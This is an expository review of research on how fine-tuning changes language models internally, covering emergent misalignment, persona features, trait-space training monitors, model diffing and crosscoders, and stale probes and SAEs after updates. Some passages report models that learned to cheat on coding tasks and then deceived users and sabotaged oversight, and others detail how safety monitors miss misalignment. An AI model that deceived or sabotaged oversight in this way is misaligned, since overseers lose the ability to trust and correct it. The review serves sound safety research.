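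Developers fix a fault by training on good answers, which can change a model well beyond the target behaviour even when it causes little or no misalignment. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of seven to nine billion weights on 1,000 questions about extreme sports, once with reckless answers and once with sensible ones. The reckless answers led to misalignment rates of 7.4 to 26.4% on unrelated questions, and the sensible ones to at most 0.46%. But the sensible answers still shifted the activations 72% as far as the reckless ones did in the Llama model and 65% as far in the Qwen model, measured along seven directions that represent traits such as honesty.

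Real training data also contains mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that the damage from training on a mixture of right and wrong answers depends on the share of wrong ones. Data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often.

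Anthropic argued that narrow training can change a model's general character, and these experiments provide the measurements that argument lacked. The measurements mainly cover bad training data. There has been less testing of the case Anthropic worries about, in which a well-meant rule teaches the wrong lesson.

### A few directions behind a broad change

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internals before and after fine-tuning, a method called *model diffing*. They fitted an SAE with 2.1 million features to the middle layer, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 questions, and calculated how much each feature's average activation had risen. They then took 1,000 features with large increases, added each one's direction to the original model's activations, and checked whether the answers became misaligned. Ten features had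 the strongest influence on misalignment.

One of the ten, the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The increase in its activation on a single prompt was enough to distinguish the misaligned models from the others.

Nadaf looked for the same structure before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the Qwen model on the same replies twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the replies were identical, any difference in the activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. In each of four unrelated fields, Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference. The four sets had an average overlap of 0.513 on a scale from 0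 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

Fine-tuning on bad data normally led to 27.7% misaligned answers, but none appeared when Nadaf removed these shared directions from the activations throughout training. Adding them to the untouched model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Random directions had no such effect. The result comes from one model. Removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so a developer could not use this method to keep a fix while blocking its side effects.

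A change can therefore spread widely and still have a compact explanation. A list of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's new faults would be long and never complete, but "the toxic persona is more active" takes one clause, and researchers can test that explanation by turning the feature down. One broad change like this may add less description length than fifty narrow exceptions. Likewise, if standing by sound advice corresponds to a few directions in the assistant's activations, a fix that strengthens them would affect many conversations and still be easy to describe.

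The persona feature explains only part of what fine-tuning changes, however. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that 7 to 27% of SAE features shifted under fine-tuning, although a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total shift. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became stronger, while those for refusal, empathy and crisis response became weaker. A developer of a medical assistant would want to know that the crisis response features had weakened, even if the persona feature explained most of the misaligned answers. The persona feature alone is also not enough to predict which questions will get a bad answer, since Betley and colleagues' model still answered most of them acceptably.

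### Forecasting the spread

Some of this unevenness is predictable from the model before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded the original models' activations on test questions and used them to predict how aligned the answers to particular questions would be after narrow fine-tuning.

Nadaf tried to forecast the effect of fine-tuning from the first training step. For each test question, he calculated how much this step would raise the probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. These values correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the change that later training produced. But a step on harmless chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than a step on insecure code did. The forecast mainly identifies questions on which the model's answers are easy to shift, and it is poor at distinguishing dangerous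 training data from safe data.

Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor that checks the model as training proceeds. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they computed a direction $d_t$ in the same way as a steering vector, using system prompts that expressed the trait or its opposite. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction:

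$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \left(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\right)\cdot d_t .$$

Here $\bar h^{(0)}$ is the average before fine-tuning and $\bar h^{(k)}$ is the average at checkpoint $k$. A statistical model estimates the misalignment rate from the seven numbers. The researchers fitted this model to earlier training runs in which they had measured the rate directly.

A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. On three datasets the monitor had not seen, it missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 safe ones. A monitor based on training loss, the usual record of a training run, missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints.

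The monitor is better at detecting misalignment than at forecasting it. In 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the model crossed the 6% line in four cases, at the same checkpoint in sixteen and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. The monitor is still useful because checking activations takes less work than judging thousands of answers.

The monitor also depends heavily on its calibration. It missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied without adjustment to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. New calibration runs on that model reduced the share missed to 16.4%. When training started from a model that was already misaligned, the monitor failed, and recalibration did not make it reliable again. This seriously limits its use across a series of fixes, because an undetected bad fix leaves a misaligned model as the starting point for the next one.

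### Reading the difference between two versions

If a developer has lost the record of a fix, model diffing may help show what the fix was for. Its simplest form subtracts the old version's activations from the new version's on the same text, $\delta = h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}}$. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, calculated this difference at the middle layer on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, then averaged it over the texts separately for each of the first five token positions.

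Researchers read the resulting vectors in two ways. One method inserts the vector into a prompt that makes the model name what the vector represents. For a model trained to express a love of cats, the names included "cat" and "kitty". The other method adds the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions. With the vector added, a model trained on false facts about baking filled its replies with baking instructions.

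The researchers tested these clues on 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven base models with one to 32 billion parameters. They gave the clues to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had learned. Other agents could only chat with the base and fine-tuned versions.

| Agent | Prompts it could try | Found the broad aim | Found much of the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
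| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A few vectors were more informative than fifty rounds of questions. Even so, the best agent usually identified the subject of the training but not its details, so an engineer might learn that a fix concerned painkillers without learning which dose it changed.

The trace also depends on how narrow the training data is. If every example concerns baking, the model can reduce its training error by shifting its predictions towards baking on all text, including web pages about other subjects. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by undoing the shift along the trace's direction. The models got worse at predicting the baking texts and other training data, but two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text.

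Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training texts weakened it considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade given for finding the broad aim. One small Llama model also learned the intended facts less well from the mixture. Broad chat training, which changes a model's behaviour a great deal, left little or no readable trace.

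Mixing ordinary data into the fine-tuning set to limit side effects also makes the fix harder to interpret afterwards. Part of the trace that disappears is itself a side effect, so losing it isn't entirely bad. But a fix that leaves no visible trace may still have changed the model substantially.

### One dictionary for two models

Activation differences combine everything that changed into one vector. A *crosscoder* separates the changes into features by fitting a single SAE-like dictionary to both versions. For the same text, it takes the old activations $x_{\text{old}}$ and the new ones $x_{\text{new}}$, converts both into feature strengths, averages the two results and keeps only the strongest entries. It then reconstructs each version's activations from the shared strengths $z$:

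$$\hat x_{\text{old}} = D_{\text{old}}\,z, \qquad \hat x_{\text{new}} = D_{\text{new}}\,z .$$

Each feature $i$ has one column in $D_{\text{old}}$ and one in $D_{\text{new}}$, and the lengths of these columns show how much each version uses it:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{old}} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{old}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{new}} \rVert}.$$

A feature that both versions use equally has $R_i = 0.5$. If a feature's columns have lengths 0.1 in the old version and 0.9 in the new one, then $R_i = 0.1$, and the feature belongs almost entirely to the new version. A value close to 1 means that fine-tuning has almost completely removed the feature.

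Ordinary crosscoders often miss narrow fixes. They are trained to reconstruct activations accurately with only a limited number of features active at once, so training favours features that occur in almost every text. A feature for standing firm about medical advice would hardly improve the average reconstruction.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the method to favour such features. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between versions and add a penalty for failing to reconstruct the activation difference:

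$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert (x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}}) - (D_{\text{new}} - D_{\text{old}})\,z_\Delta \right\rVert_2^2 .$$

Only the reserved features, $z_\Delta$, can reduce this penalty. The training texts also include replies from each version, because the effects of a fix are most visible where the two versions answer differently.

The researchers examined the three most lopsided features in each of ten fine-tuned models. In all ten, they could link at least one of these features to the new behaviour by steering and by reading the texts that activated it. The next best crosscoder did this for six models. In models with emergent misalignment, one feature controlled the harmful answers and another controlled refusals. Strengthening the first also made the original model misaligned, which again suggests that fine-tuning had amplified something already present. As a check, the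 researchers compared a model with an identical copy of itself, and all the values of $R_i$ for the reserved features lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce a false difference.

All ten attempts succeeded, which is a good result, but the test was favourable. The models came from the same families of experiments as those with readable traces, and each had learned one conspicuous thing. An ordinary fix mixed with general training data would probably be harder to find.

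### Making rare changes frequent

A fix may also have a side effect too rare for ordinary tests to catch. Aranguri and McGrath (2025), in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, exaggerate the change between two versions until such effects become common. At every step of a reply, a language model gives each possible next token a score, called a *logit*. The method takes these scores from both versions and calculates

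$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}).$$

If a fix raises a token's logit from 2 to 3, $\alpha = 0.3$ raises it to 3.3. The system picks the next token using the exaggerated logits, then repeats the calculation with that token added to the text, so small differences can build up over a reply.

Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. One in 10,000 of the model's replies to an unrelated question about a user's marriage was harmful, and amplification raised this to one in 30. This experiment is closer to a developer's situation than training on only bad examples, because a few wrong answers can easily end up in a large set of corrections.

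The method can also give early warning of unwanted behaviour. Another small model, OLMo 2, always refused a particular harmful request before a round of training and complied in one reply out of 100 afterwards. After 5% of that training, it still refused in all 50,000 ordinary samples, but the amplified version complied once in 25. The amplified rate overstates how often the behaviour will occur, so developers still have to measure it in the real model. The calculation also requires the logits of the model before and after training, which users of a closed model usually can't get in full.

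### Explaining the change itself

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that it is inadequate to explain the old and new versions of a model separately and then compare the explanations. They want an explanation to start from the change in behaviour and to take into account the model before the update, the model after it and the update itself. They list ten requirements, including that the explanation point to specific parts of the model, hold when the prompts are reworded, and make a testable causal claim.

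Their most useful proposal for judging fixes is to train a placebo model for comparison. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on harmful medical advice, then trained a second copy, the placebo, in exactly the same way on correct advice. On 93 prompts describing emergencies, the original model recommended urgent care 29% of the time. Training on the harmful advice lowered this rate by 8.6 to 29 percentage points (95% confidence interval), while training on the correct advice made no significant difference. Without the placebo, the researchers could not have told whether the harmful advice caused the drop or whether any medical fine-tuning would have.

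Comparing the old and new versions also revealed changes that were not apparent from the new model alone. In one prompt about a mild headache, a standard method for scoring each word's influence picked out "headache" in the new model. But the word whose influence had grown most since the old version was "mild", which is consistent with the model having learned to play down symptoms. An SAE fitted to both versions showed that eight of the twenty most changed features had become weaker, and none of those eight was among the new model's twenty most active features.

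The researchers then tested the explanation by copying activations from the old model into the new one. Doing this at the third-to-last layer raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 percentage points, while doing it at an early layer produced no significant recovery. This suggests that a late layer is part of the cause, though it may not be all of it.

Ciaperoni and colleagues define their framework for a sequence of versions, $M_0, \dots, M_T$, but it can miss changes that accumulate over several fixes. It counts a shift only if behaviour changes by more than a set threshold between one version and the next. With their example threshold of ten points, five fixes that each lowered the urgent-care rate by nine points would reduce it by 45 points, but none would count as a shift to explain. As with regression counts, the developer would also have to compare each version with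 the first.

### One fine-tune after another

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on a single step from one version to the next. The closest experiments to a series apply two fine-tunes in a row, and they show that the second can undo the first. In Jain and colleagues' letter-counting task, further training on the original data quickly restored the old skill. This took 100 to 1,000 steps when the original model had also practised the new task often enough, compared with about 4,500 for a model learning the skill afresh.

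The same reversibility can help a developer. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on good examples. After 200 examples, they no longer found any misalignment. But the second fine-tune may have added another wrapper without removing the first one's effects. Nadaf reports that three attempts to delete the misaligned tendency by editing the weights after training all left it in place. This also shows that some wrappers are harder to remove than the one in the counting task.

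Fine-tunes on different subjects also interfere with each other. Nadaf found that training on bad data in one field changed the model's preference for misaligned answers in another. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four fields produced more misalignment than could be explained by merging separately trained changes or by training on an equally varied harmless mixture. The experiment mixed the fields together, so it did not test whether their order matters. The results suggest that narrow training in several fields can combine to produce a general change in behaviour, and that fifty fixes with a shared flaw might do more harm than tests of each fix would indicate.

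The order of fixes should matter in principle, as it does for ordinary sequential edits. Suppose two fixes act on the same weight, which starts at 0. Fix A moves it halfway towards 1, and fix B moves it halfway towards 0. If A comes first, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to 0.25. If B comes first, it stays at 0 and then goes to 0.5. The later fix has more influence. None of the experiments above repeated the same fine-tunes in a different order, so they don't measure the size of this effect in a language model.

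A long series also makes the differences harder to read. For any given text and layer, the total change in activations over fifty fixes is exactly the sum of the individual changes:

$$h_{50} - h_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{50} (h_t - h_{t-1}).$$

If the twelfth fix makes the assistant more cautious and the thirteenth cancels that, neither appears in a comparison of the first version with the last. Comparing each version with the one before would reveal both, but the developer would need to have kept all fifty-one versions and would end up with fifty separate explanations. Minder and colleagues found that a narrow fine-tune remained readable even when they compared the final model with the version from before its chat training. This suggests that a late, narrow change can remain readable despite a much larger earlier one. They did not test whether anyone could pick out the twelfth of fifty narrow fine-tunes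 in the same way.

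## Tests of interpretability tools on updated models

When a developer updates a model, they already have interpretability tools built for the earlier version, such as an SAE with thousands of named features or a probe that flags questions about an overdose. These tools take time to build, and each is fitted to a single version of the model. If a tool gives poor results after the twelfth fix, it may be stale, meaning that the model still represents the same things but in different directions of its activation space. Or the model itself may have become harder to describe, in which case even a new tool of the same kind would do poorly.

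An interpretability tool may do worse on an updated model because the tool is out of date or because the model has become harder to interpret. Refitting the tool to the new version helps to show which. If the refitted tool works as well as the original did on the old version, the tool was just out of date. If it still does badly, the problem is more serious, because updating the tool won't make the model understandable again.

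### The cost of a frozen dictionary

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, work out the cost of a stale tool for a simplified, linear SAE. It keeps $k$ directions of the activation space and discards the rest. If the matrix $P$ projects an activation $h$ onto the kept directions, the average error is

$$\mathcal{L}(P;\Sigma) = \mathbb{E}\lVert h - Ph\rVert_2^2 = \operatorname{tr}\left[(I-P)\Sigma\right],$$

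where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, measured from their average. In words, the error is the variance in the discarded directions, so the best dictionary keeps the $k$ directions with the most variance.

Let $P_0$ be the best choice for the original model and $P_t$ the best choice for version $t$. The *staleness penalty* is the extra error from keeping the old dictionary:

$$S_t = \mathcal{L}(P_0;\Sigma_t) - \mathcal{L}(P_t;\Sigma_t) = \operatorname{tr}\left[(P_t - P_0)\Sigma_t\right] \ge 0 .$$

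It can't be negative, because no dictionary of the same size beats $P_t$ on version $t$.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference between a stale dictionary and a model that has become harder to describe. Suppose the original activations have a variance of 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the dictionary keeps only the horizontal direction, so its error is 1. A fix then rotates the whole pattern by 30 degrees. The old dictionary's error rises to $9\sin^2 30° + 1\cos^2 30° = 3$, while a refitted dictionary, which keeps the rotated direction, still has an error of 1. The staleness penalty is the difference, 2. The model is no harder to describe than before, because the refitted dictionary's error equals the original error.

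A different fix might leave the directions unchanged but raise both variances by 3, to 12 and 4. Refitting then gives the same dictionary, so the old and refitted versions both miss 4 and the staleness penalty is zero. But the share of the variance missed rises from 10% to 25%, so the model has become harder to describe with one direction.

In two dimensions the penalty equals $(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)\sin^2\theta$, where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the two variances and $\theta$ is the angle of rotation. With $d$ dimensions there are several angles between the old and new sets of directions, and the penalty lies between two limits:

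$$(\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1})\,\lVert\sin\Theta\rVert_F^2 \;\le\; S_t \;\le\; (\lambda_1 - \lambda_d)\,\lVert\sin\Theta\rVert_F^2 .$$

The $\lambda$'s are the variances of version $t$ in descending order, and $\lVert\sin\Theta\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared sines of the angles. A frozen dictionary therefore gets worse as the important directions rotate away from the ones it learned.

### Five generations of training on a model's own text

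Gupte and colleagues then followed real SAEs through a series of updates, whereas most earlier work had looked at a single update. They started with two language models, Pythia-160M (160 million weights) and Gemma-2-2B (about two billion), and trained each on text it had generated itself. Each updated model generated the text for the next round, for five generations of about 5.1 million tokens each.

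Any further training changes a model, so the researchers also trained a control series on the same amount of fresh real text. They defined *damage* as the gap between the control and the self-trained model of the same generation. They measured this gap twice, once with the original SAE frozen and once with a copy trained further on the new activations.

The self-trained models became worse at predicting real text. By the fifth generation, their perplexity was 2.13 times that of the control for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. The frozen SAE also did worse with each generation of Pythia, in all three dictionary sizes and all three SAE designs tested. The decline was greatest for the largest dictionary. In Gemma, the SAE's performance hardly changed at an early layer, but a moderate gap developed at a middle layer and a large one that kept growing at a late layer.

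Adapting the SAE removed most of the gap in reconstruction for Pythia and nearly all of it for Gemma. By the definitions above, the improvement from adapting equals the difference between the two series' staleness penalties, at least for the linear model:

$$D_{\text{frozen}} - D_{\text{adapted}} = S_{\text{self-trained}} - S_{\text{control}} .$$

So most of the failure was in the tool. The activations had moved, but a sparse dictionary could still describe them.

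The individual features did not recover as well. The researchers trained simple classifiers on 35 tasks, such as recognising a person's profession or the topic of a news item. Some classifiers used only the one, two or five most informative features, and others used all of them. In Pythia, classifiers using all the features did about as well as the control throughout. Those using only a few got worse over the generations, and adapting the SAE did not repair this. The information was still in the model but was no longer concentrated in a few features. In Gemma, adapting the SAE repaired most of the loss.

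In two further tests, the researchers switched features off and measured the effect. In one, they tried to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to recognise a profession. The self-trained models did worse than the control in most of the Pythia settings, and adapting the SAE did not consistently help. The other test showed no clear trend.

### A good fit with less useful features

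An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly and still have features that are less useful individually. Suppose the medical assistant represents two facts about a message. The number $z_1$ is $+1$ if the user is objecting and $-1$ if not, and $z_2$ is $+1$ if the subject is a drug and $-1$ if not. All four combinations are equally common. The original dictionary has one feature for each fact, so a developer can detect objections without error by reading $z_1$.

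Now rotate the two features by 45 degrees:

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

The new pair spans the same plane and reconstructs every activation exactly as before. A developer who reads both numbers can still identify every objection correctly, since $z_1 = (z_1'-z_2')/\sqrt2$. But $z_1'$ alone is $\sqrt2$ for an objection about a drug, $-\sqrt2$ for a message that is neither an objection nor about a drug, and 0 for the other two combinations. When it is 0, the developer has to guess, so the accuracy of the best single feature falls from 100% to 75%.

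The usual sparsity penalty would not prevent this. It would favour the rotated pair, because only one of the rotated features is active at a time, while both original features are always active.

The example only shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee useful features. It doesn't prove that a rotation happened in Pythia. Gupte and colleagues adapted the old SAE instead of training a new one, so they can't rule out that a new SAE would have found concentrated features again. It is therefore unclear whether Pythia became harder to describe or the adapted SAE was poor.

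The experiment also differs from a series of fixes because training a model on its own text corrects nothing, and it made both models worse. Good corrections might move the activations less, or in more orderly ways. Damage is measured relative to the control. If the frozen SAE explained 80% of the variance at the start, 70% in the control and 60% in the self-trained model, the damage would be 10 points, although the SAE had lost 20. The researchers trained each series only once, so the error bars cover the adaptation of the SAE but not chance differences between training runs. They also trained Gemma in a number format that can round very small updates to zero, which may partly explain why it changed less than Pythia.

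### Ordinary fine-tuning

Single rounds of fine-tuning are closer to what a developer does. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained separate copies of the one-billion-weight model Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. Chopra compared each copy with the original by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

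The raw activations seemed almost unchanged, with a similarity of at least 0.96 in every layer tested, but the features changed more. In a late layer, the similarity between the old and new feature strengths fell to 0.557 after training on 2,000 inference examples, and to about 0.71 for mathematics and refusals. Training on only 50 examples of tool use lowered it to 0.873.

Arithmetic partly explains the contrast. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by about 28% of that length. Activations can also share a large constant part that makes them look alike. The vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a similarity of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once the shared part $(10, 0)$ is subtracted. Chopra's SAEs subtract a fixed vector before computing features and set any feature below a threshold to zero, so a small shift can switch a feature off. The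 lower figure is probably more informative for someone who reads features. But Chopra did not refit the SAEs, so the drop could reflect SAEs that no longer fit the model, a real change in what the model represents, or both.

Chopra also argues that training a model to refuse harmful requests is unusual because it disrupts more features in an early layer than in a late one (30 versus 10). However, Chopra counted the ten most disrupted features for each unusual direction of change, so these totals reflect three such directions in the early layer and one in the late layer. Measured by cosine similarity, refusal training changed the late layer more, as the other tasks did.

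A much longer fine-tune can make an SAE useless. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) fitted an SAE to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, then trained CLIP to sort photographs into ImageNet's categories. The SAE left 22% of the variance in the activations unexplained before this training and 128% afterwards. Using the average activation for every image would leave 100% unexplained, so the original SAE was less accurate than that average on the fine-tuned model.

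The researchers counted only 19% of the original features as surviving, and they conclude that fine-tuning erased about 80% of the model's concepts. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they counted with the original SAE, which no longer fitted the model. An SAE that reconstructs nothing correctly can't reliably show which concepts are missing. To find out, they would have had to fit a second SAE to the fine-tuned model and look for the lost concepts there.

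### Probes that miss their target

It is easier with probes than with SAEs to test whether a failure lies in the tool or the model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, one with about two billion weights and one with about seven billion, then froze the probes and tested them after twelve kinds of model update. Some updates only applied *quantization*, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. The others added LoRA adapters for following instructions, refusing harmful requests or removing private data.

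Duan scored the probes by how reliably they rank positive examples above negative ones, where guessing scores 0.5. A loss of 0.05 or more counted as a large drop, and a probe scoring below 0.70 counted as unusable. Quantization caused large drops in about 2% of tests and never made a probe unusable. LoRA adapters caused large drops in 43% of tests and made about 14% of the probes unusable. Adapters trained on top of a quantized model did slightly more harm. Across all the updates, the results also depended on the type of probe.

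| What the probe detects | Typical score before the update | Large drop | No longer usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data in a prompt | 0.85 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Unsafe prompts among harmless lookalikes | 0.99 | 7.9% | 0.0% |

These averages understate the effect on a probe used as an alarm. The typical loss for the probe on harmful requests was only 0.024, but at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, the share of harmful requests it detected typically fell by 10 percentage points.

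The 2,520 tests are also not fully independent, because they come from two models and a few adapters, and the same combinations of probe and layer tended to fail each time. Still, the overall result is clear enough that the medical assistant's developer can't assume an alarm that worked before a fine-tune will work after it.

New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy. So the models still represented the property, but along a different direction from the one the old probes used.

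*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found the same thing with longer training. Probes fitted to a model at one point in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. An *affine map* (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) from the new activations to the old ones restored the probes in all nine cases, so the information was still there. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. Recovering the rest also required stretching or mixing some directions, so the two-dimensional rotation is a useful but incomplete picture.

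The same paper contains a clear example of the other failure. Some interpretability methods describe an activation in words and then check whether the activation can be rebuilt from the description. Dingeto trained a model to move its activations closer to the rebuilt versions, which should have made the descriptions more accurate, but the training removed information from the activations. Newly trained probes also failed, so the problem was in the activations and not in the tool. The model still predicted text as well as before, so an ordinary performance test would have missed the loss. Training a model to improve an interpretability score can therefore make the model harder to understand.

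### Circuits under continued training

A circuit diagram can also go out of date. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, further trained three language models on 9,171 recently revised Wikipedia pages. In the smallest, a Llama model with one billion weights, they searched for the circuit that completes sentences such as "The name of the current head of state of France is". They scored each connection by its influence on the answer, kept the top 50,000, and repeated the search after each of ten passes through the data.

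Mousavi and colleagues compared circuits by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 50,000 connections each that share 25,000 have 75,000 different connections in total, so their similarity is one third. The similarity to the original circuit dropped sharply after the first pass and kept falling. The researchers report that most of the original connections were already gone after that first pass, even though the new pages closely resembled text the model had probably seen in its original training.

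Mousavi and colleagues conclude that training keeps rewriting the model's pathways for facts. This seems to conflict with Prakash and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on arithmetic improved an existing circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches can return different connections for one mechanism, which may explain the conflict. When Mousavi and colleagues tested the original circuit in later versions of the model, it scored best near the end of training. It should have got worse if training had dismantled it, so the diagram may have changed more than the mechanism.

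The model's answers were unstable. In a longer run on the 100 most relevant pages, the small Llama model's recall of the facts peaked at 37 to 38% after three to five passes, then fell to between 20 and 23% and stayed there. Its accuracy on unrelated questions dropped from 50% to below 30%, while the training loss kept improving or stayed level. Someone watching only the loss would have thought the update was going well and could not have predicted which facts the model would recall after the next pass.

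### Tools that keep working

Interpretability tools can still work after a model is updated. Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAEs fitted to a base model usually transfer to its chat version. Gupte and colleagues cite that work as evidence of stability, while Chopra cites it as evidence that SAEs are fragile after fine-tuning. Both readings are possible because "usually" allows for exceptions. Gupte and two co-authors have also found that SAEs can stay reliable after pruning, which removes some of a model's weights. Together with Duan's results for quantization, this suggests that tools are fairly safe to reuse after updates meant to preserve behaviour, but need to be rechecked after updates meant to change it.

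Another approach is to build the interpretability tool into the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. According to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), it is the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable.

Steerling-8B has an extra module just before its output. The module splits the activation $h$ into named concepts and a remainder, so that $h = \sum_i a_i c_i + u$. Here $c_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, $a_i$ is its strength, and $u$ covers whatever the names do not. The score of a possible next token $y$ is then an exact sum:

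$$\ell_y = \sum_i a_i\,(c_i\cdot W_y) + u\cdot W_y ,$$

where $W_y$ is the token's row in the output matrix. A developer can see how much each concept added to a word's score, and can turn a concept up or down without retraining. To train the module, Guide Labs collected over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with them.

This sum stays exact after any fix that keeps the module in place, but the concepts' labels can become inaccurate. For example, fine-tuning might lead the model to use the direction called "medical caution" for something else. However, two of the model's interpretability scores improved after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. More of the output passed through the concepts, and the concepts' directions matched their labels better. Madsen and colleagues say that the cause is unclear.

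This is the best evidence so far that changing a model's behaviour can make its internals easier to read. However, it comes from the model's developer, covers one broad round of training, and uses scores designed for this architecture. The scores don't measure whether a person can predict the model's replies. The design reduces performance somewhat. Steerling-8B's average on standard tests is within about 10% of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training.

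### Repairs and their costs

For an ordinary model, the most direct repair is to train the old sparse autoencoder (SAE) further on the new activations. This needs no labelled data, and Gupte and colleagues' results suggest that it restores most of the reconstruction quality. Checking that each feature's name still fits takes more work. An SAE with 16,384 features needs 16,384 checks after each adaptation, or about 820,000 over fifty fixes. A language model can do much of this work, but someone still has to test whether each feature is useful, because reconstruction quality doesn't show this.

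Probes are cheaper to recalibrate. The developer runs the old and new versions on the same texts and finds the matrix $A$ and the shift $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert A\,h_i^{\text{new}} + b - h_i^{\text{old}}\rVert_2^2 .$$

The developer then applies the old probe to $A h^{\text{new}} + b$, without having to label the texts again. Duan reports that realigning the activations without labels repaired all 111 stale probes in a smaller set of tests. Duan also reports that information available before an update helps predict which probes will fail, so the developer can check those first.

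The method has two weaknesses over a long series of fixes. First, the developer has to keep a working copy of the old version, or at least its activations on a fixed set of texts. Second, the map makes the new activations resemble the old ones as closely as possible, whatever caused the difference. If a fix has changed how the assistant understands objections, and not only where it represents them, the map may hide part of that change. A small labelled test after each recalibration would help to detect this.

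Dingeto proposes training the model to stay readable. During training, small linear classifiers predict chosen facts from the activations, and their errors count towards the model's loss. In Pythia-160M, new probes could then detect 64 chosen words with scores of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without this training. With 64 words, the effect on the model's ability to predict text was too small to distinguish from zero, but with 512 words the model became noticeably worse at it. The benefit did not extend to words that Dingeto had not chosen, and it wore off within a few hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning. A developer would therefore have to include the classifiers in every later fix, or at least at regular intervals.

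A developer can also limit how far fine-tuning moves the activations in the first place. Morelli and colleagues tested two penalties on CLIP. The plain one adds the squared size of the change, $\lVert\Delta h\rVert_2^2$, to the training loss. The other uses the original SAE, with dictionary $D$ and $p$ features:

$$\lambda_1\lVert \Delta h - D\,\Delta z\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k:\,z_k^{\text{old}}=0}\lvert z_k^{\text{new}}\rvert .$$

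The first term penalises any change that the existing features can't express. The second penalises features that become active on an image where they were inactive before. The model can still strengthen or weaken the features it already uses. For example, it can learn to recognise a fire truck by giving more weight to "ladder" and less to "red paint".

| Version of CLIP | Variance the original SAE misses | Original features kept | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average on harder variants |
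|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22% | 100% | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 128% | 19% | 81.3% | 59.1% |
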